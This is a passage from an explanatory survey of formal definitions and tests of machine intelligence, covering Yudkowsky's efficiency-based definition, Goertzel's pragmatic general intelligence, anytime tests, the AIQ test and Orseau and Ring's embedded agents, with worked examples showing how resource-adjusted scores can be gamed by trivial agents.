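Yudkowsky mentions a principle from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a well-designed AI should gain nothing by moving a small amount of computing from one internal task to another. A designer can use this principle to compare algorithms within one AI, but an outside observer can't use it to measure the whole AI without first knowing that the AI balances its resources well.

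Choosing a single resource, as the worked example does, avoids the need for prices, but the ranking then depends on the choice.

### What counts as a resource

One comment on the economic post defines a resource as something useful for several goals, where using it for one leaves less for the others. What counts as a resource then depends on the agent's ultimate goals. If a program's only goal is to win tonight's chess game on a computer it won't need tomorrow, it has no reason to save computing steps. The commenter concludes that efficiency matters for intermediate goals but never for achieving everything the agent values.

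Another reader argued that any need for efficiency could be part of the goal. If a task rewards quick answers, a slow agent does badly at it, so the definition doesn't have to mention resources.

Both objections concern what computation is worth to the agent. But the person measuring the agent may have other uses for the computer, and can count steps whether or not the agent values them. The resulting score is still useful for choosing a program, but it depends on the measurer's needs, so it can't be a universal ranking of minds.

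Another objection involves a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that thinks like a second-grader using a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Yudkowsky can agree that it is more powerful, because he keeps "optimization power" as a separate term for raw impact. The remaining disagreement, as with Legg and Hutter, is about what the word "intelligence" should mean.

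### Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted Yudkowsky's definition in a 2012 book chapter on whether AI could rapidly improve itself. They observed that two agents can have the same optimization power even though one seems to optimize more intelligently. They also hoped the definition would avoid objections to those based on human abilities.

A sentence in the draft chapter that Muehlhauser shared for comment in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* conflicted with the definition. It suggested that extra computing resources could make AIs vastly more intelligent. A reader replied that by the chapter's own definition, extra hardware increases only optimization power. Another suggested using that term in the sentence instead.

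A third commenter thought that dividing by resources would make people count as less intelligent when they received more money than they could use well. Someone replied that the definition counts the resources needed for a task, not the resources owned, so a person who can solve a problem for \$5 can still solve it for \$5 after receiving a million. The third commenter accepted this.

The reply covers money that stays in the bank, but it doesn't help an agent that spends extra resources on a small improvement. If the learning agent could also run for a million steps and reach 20 bits, doing so would lower its score from 0.01 to 0.00002, even though it had lost no ability. To avoid this, the measurer has to specify the target or the budget in advance.

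### Inside and outside the agent

Another commenter on the draft pointed out that if the definition counts all resources, bacteria might score as smarter than humans. If a bacterium achieves one bit with a billionth of the resources that a person needs for a million bits, its ratio is 1,000 times higher. Yudkowsky would reply that a bacterium fails the cross-domain requirement, and one of his criteria is that nothing unable to build a wooden wagon should score very high. But without a formula for breadth, the ratio alone violates that criterion.

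The same commenter proposed separating internal resources, such as a larger brain, from external ones, such as a larger bank account. In Legg and Hutter's framework, internal resources affect only which actions the agent chooses, while external ones affect what it can do. Intelligence would then be optimization power with the available actions held constant. Bribing the person who runs a puzzle test would no longer count as solving the puzzle more intelligently. The agents should also receive the same observations, so that a sighted person doesn't score higher than a blind one just because they see more.

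This deals with money, but it no longer divides optimization power by resources, as Yudkowsky proposed. If only the actions and observations have to be the same, an agent can use unlimited internal computing, so the exhaustive agent ranks first again.

Another reader doubted that the boundary was clear. Hands seem external because they let a brain do more, but losing them would also make it harder to take notes and work through a problem. The reader also asked whether a computer's power supply is external, and imagined a fair contest in which an AI gets a human body, human senses and a silicon brain that runs on blood sugar (a human brain uses about 20 watts). But if the AI failed to keep the body breathing, it would die before solving many problems, and the reader despaired of giving any system a single intelligence number.

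The best defence of the distinction is that a tester can draw the boundary for a particular comparison, for example by giving two chess programs the same processor, time and legal moves. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* suggests the more general criterion that intelligence helps an agent both choose and carry out its plans, whereas wealth mainly helps it carry them out. Computing power would usually count as internal to the agent by this standard.

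In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, but he warns that the definition may not suit the question of how fast AI could improve itself. Historical records rarely show how narrow a target someone hit among all possible outcomes, so he thinks it may be wiser to study growth in observable quantities.

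## 2010–2021: Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence

Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by resources but never gave a complete formula. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source artificial general intelligence project OpenCog, published a complete formula in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He started from Legg and Hutter's measure, so his formula divides expected reward, rather than bits of optimization power, by resources.

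The paper defines *pragmatic general intelligence* as an agent's expected success across goals and environments that the evaluator has weighted. *Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* divides each success by the computing the agent used for it. Goertzel wanted to describe the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialized in particular environments and goals. In *A Formal Model of Intelligent Agents* (2014), Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller later complained that very general models such as Hutter's had yielded few specific lessons for engineers.

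### Goals apart from environments

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the reward rule is part of the environment. A game that rewards correct guesses of the number of heads is therefore a different environment from one that rewards wrong guesses. Goertzel (2021), who restates both definitions in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, would treat the two games as one environment with two goals. A goal $g$ is a function that maps the history so far to a reward from 0 to 1.

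The agent receives the goal as an input, alongside its observations and rewards. Unlike Legg and Hutter's agents, it doesn't have to infer the task from rewards, though it still has to understand the goal.

The pragmatic general intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T} \nu(\mu) \cdot \gamma(g, \mu) \cdot \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|) \cdot V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

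- $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of the environment $\mu$. It replaces $2^{-K}$ and need not depend on program length.
- $\gamma(g, \mu)$ is the weight of the goal $g$ in that environment. Winning at chess can have a large weight in an environment with a chessboard and none in the coin game.
- $T$ is a period of consecutive cycles and $|T|$ is its length. $\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)$ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length, and 0 otherwise. Three moves, for example, are too few to judge a game of chess.
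- $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect during $T$.

Suppose the only environment is the coin game, with coins that land heads nine times in ten. The evaluator gives the goal of guessing correctly a weight of 3/4 and the goal of guessing wrongly a weight of 1/4, and judges both over the first ten rounds, with a reward of 0.1 for each success. A program that always guesses 2 has an expected reward of 0.81 for the first goal and 0.19 for the second, so it scores 0.655. A program that reads the goal and guesses 2 for the first and 0 for the second has expected rewards of 0.81 and 0.99, so it scores 0.855.

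This formula reduces to $\Upsilon$ if the evaluator sets $\nu(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, admits only environments whose total reward is at most 1, gives each environment the single goal of collecting the rewards that environment provides, and uses the agent's whole life as the only period.

The last choice uses the notation a little loosely, because $\tau$ depends on a period's length, not its start. If ten cycles is a natural length, then cycles 1 to 10, 2 to 11, 3 to 12 and so on all qualify. An agent that runs forever and earns 0.5 in each of these periods has an infinite score. Goertzel limits the definition to cases where the sum converges, and an evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing one period for each goal.

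The time-scales also affect how much a goal counts. A goal with five natural lengths enters the sum five times. A goal that gives a reward of up to 1 in each of 1,000 cycles can contribute 1,000 times as much as a goal that gives one only once. The evaluator can lower $\gamma$ to compensate, but $\gamma$ then no longer measures the goal's importance.

Goertzel says in *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence* (2011) that his papers on this theory prove "no deep, interesting theorems". He used mathematics mainly to make his ideas more precise, and hoped others would turn some of them into theorems.

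### Dividing by the computing spent

The efficient version adds a resource term to the same sum:

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T,\, Q} \frac{\nu(\mu) \cdot \gamma(g, \mu) \cdot \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|) \cdot \eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q} \cdot V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

$Q$ is an amount of resources, and $\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)$ is the probability that the agent uses exactly this amount while pursuing the goal $g$ in the environment $\mu$ during $T$. This is a probability because the agent may act partly at random. If the agent always uses the same amount, $\eta$ is 1 for that amount and 0 for all others, and the formula reduces to the expected reward divided by that amount.

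Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into the single number $Q$ "for simplicity". Counting memory gives Block's look-up table a large $Q$. If storing one entry counts as much as one step, a player using the $6 \times 10^{18}$-entry table for 40 rounds of the coin game can't score more than $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$ for a total reward of 1. But the formula doesn't specify how many steps a unit of memory is worth, so the evaluator has to choose the weights, as in Yudkowsky's version. It also leaves out the work of filling in the table, because $Q$ covers only the resources the agent uses while it pursues the goal.

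### The three agents re-scored

In the worked example, suppose environments A, B and C keep their weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and each has one goal and one period. $Q$ is the number of steps an agent takes per decision. It is constant for each agent, so an agent's efficient score is its old score divided by $Q$.

| Agent | Υ | Steps per decision | Υ divided by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 0.875 | 1,000,000 | 0.000000875 |
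| Learning | 0.70 | 1,000 | 0.0007 |
| Fixed-response | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

The order reverses, and the fixed-response agent scores about 430 times as much as the learning agent. Counting total steps over a lifetime would give the same order, as long as all three agents make the same number of decisions.

The fixed-response agent scores highest because the reward is capped, while the number of computing steps can grow without limit. No agent can earn more than 0.875 in these environments, which is less than three times what the fixed-response agent earns, so an agent that takes three or more steps per decision can't beat it. An agent that earned 0.001 with one step would outrank every agent that takes more than 875 steps. Under this formula, doubling the computing lowers an agent's score unless it at least doubles the reward.

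Schaul and colleagues cite Goertzel's measure as a simple example of weighting performance by resources, an approach they call "seriously flawed". "Hyperactive" agents can exploit it by acting randomly and extremely fast, which in effect multiplies a low reward by a large number.

The ranking also depends on which resource use the evaluator counts. Suppose every decision takes another 10,000 steps to read the sensors and send the action. The fixed-response agent then scores 0.00003, the learning agent 0.00006 and the exhaustive agent 0.0000009, so the learning agent comes first. It leads whenever this shared overhead is between about 750 steps and 4 million steps. Above 4 million, the exhaustive agent leads, because its own million steps are then a small part of the total. A robot that uses most of its energy to move could be in this position. Goertzel's formula allows an evaluator to count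 such overhead but doesn't specify whether they should.

### What the choice of distributions can change

An evaluator who doesn't want the fixed-response agent to win can choose different weights for the environments. How much this helps depends on the reward per step in each environment:

| Agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Learning | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
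| Fixed-response | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

An agent's efficient score is the weighted sum of its row. The fixed-response agent earns nothing in C, so the learning agent wins if C has all the weight. But if the weight is split between A and C, the learning agent wins only if C has more than 99.9% of it. So the evaluator has to remove nearly every task at which a trivial agent sometimes succeeds. That would exclude any multiple-choice test, since always ticking the first of four boxes gets about a quarter of the answers right.

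The exhaustive agent can't score higher than the learning agent, whatever weights the evaluator gives these three environments, because it earns at most 2.5 times as much in any of them and takes 1,000 times as many steps. To change the ranking, the evaluator would have to add environments in which the exhaustive agent earns more than 1,000 times as much as the learning agent. The 300-digit version of the factoring game would not qualify, because trial division would take far more than a million steps there.

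The freedom to choose goals is more useful. A goal can be any function of the history, so the reward can be 0 until the agent meets a standard. Suppose the three agents earn their values every time, not just on average, and each goal now gives a reward of 1 if the agent's old total reward is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The fixed-response agent fails in every environment and scores 0. The learning agent passes in A and B and scores 0.00075. The exhaustive agent passes in all three but scores only 0.000000875.

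With such goals, an agent that passes in an environment scores 1 divided by the number of steps it uses there, so the agent that meets the standard in the fewest steps ranks first. An engineer with a fixed specification may want exactly this. But the score no longer gives any credit for exceeding the standard, and the learning agent's failure in C hardly matters because the exhaustive agent takes so many steps to succeed there that it gains little from it.

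### Averaging the ratio

When an agent's cost varies, the formula averages $1/Q$ instead of dividing by the average of $Q$. Suppose an agent spends 1 step half the time and 1,000 steps the other half, and is equally successful either way. The formula multiplies its expected reward by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.5005$$

The agent takes 500.5 steps on average, so dividing by that average would multiply the expected reward by only $1/500.5$, or about 0.002. Running the agent 1,000 times would take about 500,000 steps, which is 0.002 runs per step. The formula's factor is 250 times as high because the short runs dominate the average of $1/Q$, although the long runs account for nearly all of the steps.

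The average of $1/Q$ is at least 1 divided by the average of $Q$, and the two are equal only if resource use never varies. So if two agents earn the same rewards and use the same resources on average, the one whose resource use varies more can score far higher.

The formula also averages reward and resource use separately within each combination of environment, goal and period. Suppose an agent gives up after 1 step in half its runs, earning nothing, and takes 1,000 steps to earn 1 in the other half. The formula multiplies its expected reward of 0.5 by 0.5005, the average of 1/steps, to get about 0.25. Dividing each run's reward by its number of steps before averaging gives only 0.0005, because the 1-step runs earned nothing.

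An agent can exploit this separation by choosing at random, once at the start of its life, to behave like the fixed-response agent (with probability 3/4) or the exhaustive agent (with probability 1/4). Its expected reward in the worked example is $0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.875 = 0.444$, and its average of $1/Q$ is 0.75. It therefore scores 0.333, more than either of the agents it imitates. The formula multiplies these two averages even though the high rewards come from runs that use a lot of computation and the high values of $1/Q$ come from runs that use little.

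Dividing each run's reward by the compute that run used would lower this agent's score to 0.225. Dividing its expected reward by its average compute would lower it to 0.0000018. Under either method, an agent that mixes two others always scores between them. Both methods still rank the fixed-response agent first, so they fix the averaging but not the problem with dividing reward by compute.

### Time, space and energy as separate objectives

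As an alternative to division, Goertzel also suggests that the evaluator could treat low use of time, space and energy as separate objectives and balance them against the agent's success at its other goals. He mentions Pareto optimization as one framework for this. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An agent is Pareto-optimal if no other agent dominates it.

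This approach works well for the two coin-game programs. The program with the counters guesses as well as the one that recounts all past results, but takes fewer steps and stores less, so it dominates the other. A ratio also distinguishes the two, but it ranks the fixed-response agent above both.

In the worked example, the exhaustive agent earns the most reward, the fixed-response agent takes the fewest steps, and the learning agent is in between on both counts. No agent dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal and the evaluator gets no ranking. This resembles the partial ordering that Yudkowsky was willing to accept.

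Adding objectives usually leaves more pairs of agents unranked. If two agents were equally likely to be ahead on each objective, and the objectives were independent, one agent would dominate the other half the time with two objectives and one time in eight with four (success, time, space and energy). In practice the chance with four is probably higher, because a program that takes more time often uses more energy too.

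To choose a single winner, an evaluator can set a penalty per computing step and subtract the total penalty from the reward. In the worked example, the exhaustive agent has the highest net reward if the penalty per step is below about 0.00000018. The learning agent does best between that value and 0.0004, and the fixed-response agent does best above 0.0004. By setting the penalty, the evaluator chooses how much a correct decision is worth relative to a computing step. Dividing reward by computation doesn't allow this choice, because multiplying every agent's computation by the same penalty doesn't change the order of the ratios.

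Separate objectives also fit Goertzel's broader 2021 view of intelligence. He considers intelligence open-ended, thinks no number or list of numbers captures it, and treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect among several. He thinks people shouldn't build or understand real general intelligences as systems that maximize a single utility function.

### Who chooses the distributions

An evaluator who gives all the weight to chess can use the pragmatic measure to rank Deep Blue among the most intelligent agents in the world. In 2017 Goertzel himself called this kind of dependence on the evaluator a weakness. Goertzel and Monroe write in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that such a definition always depends on who defines the measure of complexity.

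They add that the details stop mattering for very complex things, but that real intelligence deals with things of medium complexity. The first claim holds for $K$ but not for weights of $2^{-K}$, because a given number of extra bits shrinks the weight by the same factor however complex the environment is.

Υ has the same weakness. Hibbard showed in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011) that it is biased unless someone restricts the choice of reference machine. Goertzel's evaluator makes more choices, but they are easier to inspect. Anyone can see that a list of weighted tasks contains only chess, but a universal machine that favours chess may be hard to tell apart from others.

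Goertzel and Monroe accept specialization because any system with finite resources is better at some things than at others, and according to current physics every real system has finite resources. People, for example, are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions. They conclude that a totally general intelligence is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one in mathematics.

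This explains why every real agent is specialized, but it doesn't follow that each evaluator should use different weights. Decathletes are specialized too, and they all compete in the same ten events. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the most natural choice for people is to base them on the world they live in. The argument supports that choice better than it supports letting each evaluator choose freely.

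Goertzel's own proposal for such a choice is the Embodied Communication Prior, which he presented in 2009. It gives more weight to goals and environments that members of a community can more easily communicate to one another. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, list five ways of communicating: using language, pointing, demonstrating an action, making a picture or sound, and showing one's own intentions. For example, tying a knot is easy to demonstrate, but a program that specifies the movements may be long, so this goal would get more weight under Goertzel's prior than under $2^{-K}$.

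They also argue that an agent can need much less computing if its design already reflects how the everyday world works. The agent could learn the basic structure of space and time from data, but doing so thoroughly would take far more processing power. The efficient measure favours the agent with built-in knowledge because $Q$ leaves out the earlier work done by its designers or by evolution.

Goertzel measures the breadth of an agent's abilities separately. Each context, a combination of environment, goal and period, contributes a share of the agent's efficient score. The agent's *intellectual breadth* is the entropy of these shares. It is 0 if the whole score comes from one context, and $\log_2 n$ bits if $n$ contexts contribute equally.

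With the original weights for A, B and C, the exhaustive agent has a breadth of 1.38 bits, the learning agent 1.20 and the fixed-response agent 0.65, out of a possible 1.58. The number of steps doesn't affect these figures because each agent takes the same number in every environment. The fixed-response agent is the most efficient of the three but also the narrowest. Breadth doesn't measure how well an agent performs, so an agent that earned 1% of the exhaustive agent's reward in every environment would also have a breadth of 1.38 bits. Breadth also depends on the weights, and if only chess has any weight, every agent that earns any reward in it has a breadth of 0.

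Goertzel and Monroe raise a further doubt about definitions of this kind. They suggest that much of intelligence may lie in finding the right language for describing reality and the right way to measure complexity, and that optimizing after that is just "mathematical crunching". In both of Goertzel's definitions, the evaluator chooses the complexity measure before the agent starts, so the agent earns credit for finding a better measure only if that helps it achieve the goals it is given.

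## 2010–2025: Measures with a clock or a fixed budget

Dividing reward by computing steps favours agents that do almost nothing. A tester can instead set a limit on time or steps in advance and score only what an agent achieves within it. An agent then earns no credit for using less than the limit.

José Hernández-Orallo, who introduced the C-Test, and the computer scientist David Dowe proposed an "anytime test" in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wanted it to suit any person, animal or machine, however fast or slow. The tester should also be able to stop at any moment and still have a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

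### Choosing environments for a short test

$\Upsilon$ adds up rewards over infinitely many environments and cycles, so a practical test has to use a sample. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think the weights $2^{-K}$ would produce a poor sample, because they estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight.

Environments with long programs aren't necessarily difficult either. An environment could offer two actions per cycle and behave trivially unless the agent's first 20 actions follow one particular sequence. Its program may be very long, but an agent that acts at random has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the complicated part.

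Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore accept only environments with two properties:

- *Reward-sensitive* environments never reach a point where the agent's choices stop mattering. Within some fixed number of further actions, different choices must lead to different total rewards. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses, but it could pass if losing in 45 moves earned more points than losing in 25.
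- *Balanced* environments give rewards from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random averages 0 in the long run. If rewards were never negative, an inept agent could build up a high total just by acting often.

One of their examples is a 9 × 9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, each repeat a fixed series of moves. An agent at distance $d$ from Good and $e$ from Evil earns a reward of $1/(d+1) - 1/(e+1)$. An agent on the same cell as Good, with Evil five cells away, earns $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$. If Good always moves left, an agent can move at random until it earns more than 0.5 and then keep moving left, which earns close to 1 on average.

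To draw the sample, they use weights of $2^{-Kt^{max}}$, based on a variant of Levin complexity:

$$Kt^{max}(\mu, n) = \min_p \{l(p) + \log_2(\text{slowest response of } p \text{ in the first } n \text{ cycles})\}$$

The minimum is taken over all programs $p$ that compute the environment $\mu$. The slowest response is the largest number of steps $p$ takes to answer any action, after any history of actions. The weights are therefore the same for every agent, even if some actions take longer to simulate than others. $Kt^{max}$ penalizes slow responses but not the number of cycles. If an environment takes 10 steps per cycle for a million cycles, ordinary Levin complexity adds about 23 bits for its running time, while $Kt^{max}$ adds about 3.

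### Ways to cheat a clock

This penalty leaves out the agent's own computing, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also want to count. They argue that a definition ignoring it makes building intelligent systems look easier than it is, because an exhaustive search would be good enough. They also consider a system more adaptable if it quickly finds a reasonable action and improves it when given more time.

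*On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) had pointed out that a time limit introduces a new difficulty, because an agent can deliberately vary how long it takes to act. If the tester adds up all rewards within the limit, a very fast agent that does slightly better than chance can beat a slower, more capable one. If the tester averages rewards over the agent's actions, the agent can stop acting when its average is high. Suppose random actions earn 1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that acts at random until its average is positive, and then does nothing, scores about 0.57 if it has plenty of time.

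Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's remedy is to ignore some of the latest rewards when an agent stops early. If the agent has performed $n$ actions, the last at time $t$ in a session of length $\tau$, its score is the average of only the first $n \cdot t/\tau$ rewards, rounded down to a whole number. An agent that acts once, one second into a 100-second session, and then waits scores 0, because a hundredth of a reward rounds down to none.

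The remedy works against agents that stop after a lucky start, but waiting removes bad rewards from the score as well as good ones. Suppose an agent performs 100 actions in the first half of a session, with an average reward of 0.6 over the first 50 and 0.2 over the rest. If it does nothing in the second half, only the first 50 actions count, and it scores 0.6 instead of 0.4.

### The anytime test

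The test adjusts both the difficulty and the time limit as it goes:

1. Start with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment that the agent hasn't seen, with a complexity between the current level minus 1 and the current level. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and try again.
3. Let the agent act until the time limit and record its average reward $R$.
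4. Multiply the level by $1 + R/2$ and the time limit by 1.5, then return to step 2.

The score at any moment is the average of $R$ over all environments so far. An agent that earns 0.8 at level 10 moves up to level 14, and one that earns −0.8 moves down to level 6.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made these changes proportional to the reward to prevent another way of cheating. If any loss lowered the level, an agent could alternate between earning nearly 1 in an easy environment and deliberately losing 0.01 to return to easy ones. It would average about 0.5 without facing a hard environment. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the level by half, and the agent needs a reward of −2/3 to bring it back down. Alternating still yields an average of 1/6, but only until the easy environments run out.

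The early time limits are too short for people to act. A person who needs one second per action earns 0 in the first 35 environments, because each lasts less than a second. Ten minutes is enough for 48 environments, so if the person averages 0.3 in the other 13, the final score is 0.08. A program that can act within a microsecond and averages 0.3 throughout scores 0.3.

Speed matters less the longer the test runs, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say, but its influence fades very slowly because each new environment takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. After ten hours the person has seen 58 environments and scores 0.12. Reaching 0.27, or 90% of the program's score, would take 350 environments and about $10^{56}$ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. A tester could start with a limit of one second instead, but the score would not be comparable with scores from tests that start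 at a microsecond.

They also define a version that limits the number of interactions instead of the time, so a slow agent can score as well as a fast one but takes longer to test. They suggest running both versions on an unknown agent. If it does badly with the clock and well without it, it is probably intelligent but slow. Running both seems more informative than using the clocked version alone, which can't distinguish a slow agent from an incompetent one.

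The score is the average reward, not the complexity level the agent reaches. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the level to keep rising without limit, even for an agent that acts at random, because the easier environments run out. In the long run, an agent's score therefore depends on how well it does in ever more complex environments. They argue that an intelligent agent's score will stay above 0 because complex environments contain many simple patterns, but they say this still needs to be confirmed for $Kt^{max}$.

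### People and Q-learning

In 2011 a group that included both of them tried out a version of the test by comparing people with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, *Comparing humans and AI agents*). In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates an entry after every attempt.

According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), the environments had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them, and a fixed random path determined which states brought rewards or punishments. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a common file compression program. This estimate drops the $Kt^{max}$ penalty for slow responses, because it depends only on how much gzip can shorten the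 description.

People did no better than Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the results raise many questions, including whether a universal distribution is the right way to choose environments. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

Their explanation is plausible. A table works well when there are only a few situations to record, and most of what people know about the world is useless in an abstract space with nine states. The trial is therefore better evidence about the choice of environments than about the relative intelligence of people and Q-learning. The two also took different versions of the test, according to the news report *Keeping tabs on Skynet* (2011), and the people used an interface the researchers had designed for them. This difference in presentation could also have affected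 the results.

### A budget for learning

The anytime test counts every reward from the start of an environment, so exploring first can lower an agent's score. Schaul and colleagues propose to give the agent a fixed time budget for each environment, which it divides into a learning phase, where rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't go back. Its score is the average reward of the episodes it completes after switching, or 0 if it never switches.

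In the earlier example, the agent that explored for 80 cycles was still far behind after 100 cycles. If it can use those 80 cycles as a learning phase, it scores 1.0 and beats the agent that earned 0.9 from the start. Schaul and colleagues also considered measuring how much an agent improves, but an agent could then raise its score by deliberately doing badly at first.

Their method can compare very different systems. A program that reasons without learning can skip the learning phase, while one that evolves its strategy can use nearly the whole budget on it. They would prefer the environment to keep running while the agent decides, so that slow agents do worse when the situation changes quickly.

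### Legg and Veness's test

Legg and Joel Veness turned $\Upsilon$ into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which samples programs instead of calculating complexities. The test generates random bits until they form a complete program, so short programs automatically get more weight. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs.

Sampling saves a great deal of computation. According to Legg and Veness, the C-Test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single program of 15 symbols. But with sampling, they know the length of only one program for each environment, and it may not be the shortest.

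Their reference machine is BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, plus an added command that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the BF program reads the agent's actions and outputs an observation and a reward from −100 to 100. One bit of the program determines whether the signs of all rewards are reversed. Because this bit is set at random, a random agent has an AIQ of 0.

Legg and Veness limit each environment program to 1,000 steps per cycle and discard any that exceed this, which leaves about 90% of them. A program that needs 1,001 steps thus gets no weight, whereas $Kt^{max}$ would add only about 10 bits to its complexity. The exact limit seems to matter little, because raising it had no measurable effect on the results.

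They tested six kinds of agents. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which acts at random.
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the simplest form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of it.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that Veness and colleagues had built.

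This is the order they expected. Shorter runs lowered the scores of the learning agents because they had less time to learn. The order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose more complex model of the world seems to take longer to learn. Attempts to modify it to do equally well in shorter runs failed.

The results also held up when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of rewards and observations. But they acknowledge that they tried only one basic reference machine. Their test suggests that an ordinary choice of machine can produce a sensible ranking, but it doesn't show that other ordinary choices would produce the same one.

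**The step limit applies only to the environments. Legg and Veness describe no limit on the agents' own computing.** MC-AIXI can simulate more or fewer possible futures before it acts, and its AIQ consistently increased when it simulated more, with no penalty for the extra computation. Legg and Veness ran 10,000 sampled programs in each test of the other agents, but not in tests of MC-AIXI, because it needed much more computation. This limited how much they could test it but did not lower its score. AIQ is faithful to $\Upsilon$ in this respect, since $\Upsilon$ also ignores how much computation an agent uses.

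### An environment that can change at every step

Gavane's *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (2014) lets the environment change at any step of the agent's execution, not just after it acts, so the agent's computing affects its score without a separate penalty. Gavane proves that some agents come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and that an agent's score depends on how much it can compute in parallel.

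A real-time version of the factoring game illustrates both effects. Suppose the reward starts at 1 and halves every 100 steps, and each division takes 10 steps. An agent that tries 24 primes one after another needs 240 steps and earns 0.19. With 24 processors, it can try them all at once in 10 steps and earn 0.93. If the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, trial division earns almost nothing. In the original game, where the environment waited for the agent, trial division earned 1/2 in every case.

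### Programs within $t$ steps and $l$ bits

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a 2012 conference paper, take the idea further in three stages. They start by merging $\Upsilon$ with bounded optimality. Only programs that take at most $t$ steps per cycle and fit into $l$ bits of memory are eligible, and the best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^{t,l}} V(\pi)$$

$\Pi^{t,l}$ is the set of eligible programs, and $V(\pi)$ is the expected utility of program $\pi$ over a weighted mixture of environments. If a program doesn't finish in time, the machine outputs a default action.

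The $l$ bits have to hold the program's code and everything it remembers. In the coin game, the program that recounts all past results needs about 2 bits to store each one, so it would fill 8,000 bits before round 4,000. The other program needs only 60 bits for three counters that can each reach a million. The memory limit therefore favours the program with counters, as the time limit does.

Programs in this set can also rewrite themselves. In each cycle, a program outputs both an action and the code for the next cycle. That code must fit within the same limits. A program can therefore replace a slow routine with a faster one.

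Orseau and Ring's best agent itself stays within $t$ steps, whereas AIXItl limits only the programs it chooses from. The agent is an ordinary program that a computer could run, but nobody can compute which program it is, because the mixture of environments is incomputable.

More recently, Fuller, Sawyer, Oswald and Ferguson took up limited resources in *Resource-Relativized Legg–Hutter Intelligence* (2025).

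### The agent's memory inside the environment

A real agent's memory is part of the world, where someone can read it, damage it or install new software. In Orseau and Ring's second stage, the environment therefore contains the agent's code and memory. The agent proposes a program for the next cycle, and the environment decides which program runs. At this stage, a separate machine with unlimited computing power still executes the agent's code.

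This means two programs that make the same guesses can get different scores. An environment that contains the code of both coin-game programs can reward the one with the counters and not the other.

Because of the same access, no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. For each agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that recognizes its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. But giving up control over its own code lets the agent predict changes to itself, such as new sensors that an engineer plans to install. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't make such predictions even in principle, although a Gödel machine could accept new code from outside if it came with a suitable proof.

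### The environment computes the agent

The third stage removes the separate machine. The environment now runs the agent's program in the same way as it runs everything else. It determines how much computing the agent gets, so the definition no longer needs a time limit. The value of an agent after a history $\pi_{<t}$ is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\gamma_t \, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

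$\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment produces this state. The function $u$ measures how good the history is, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$.

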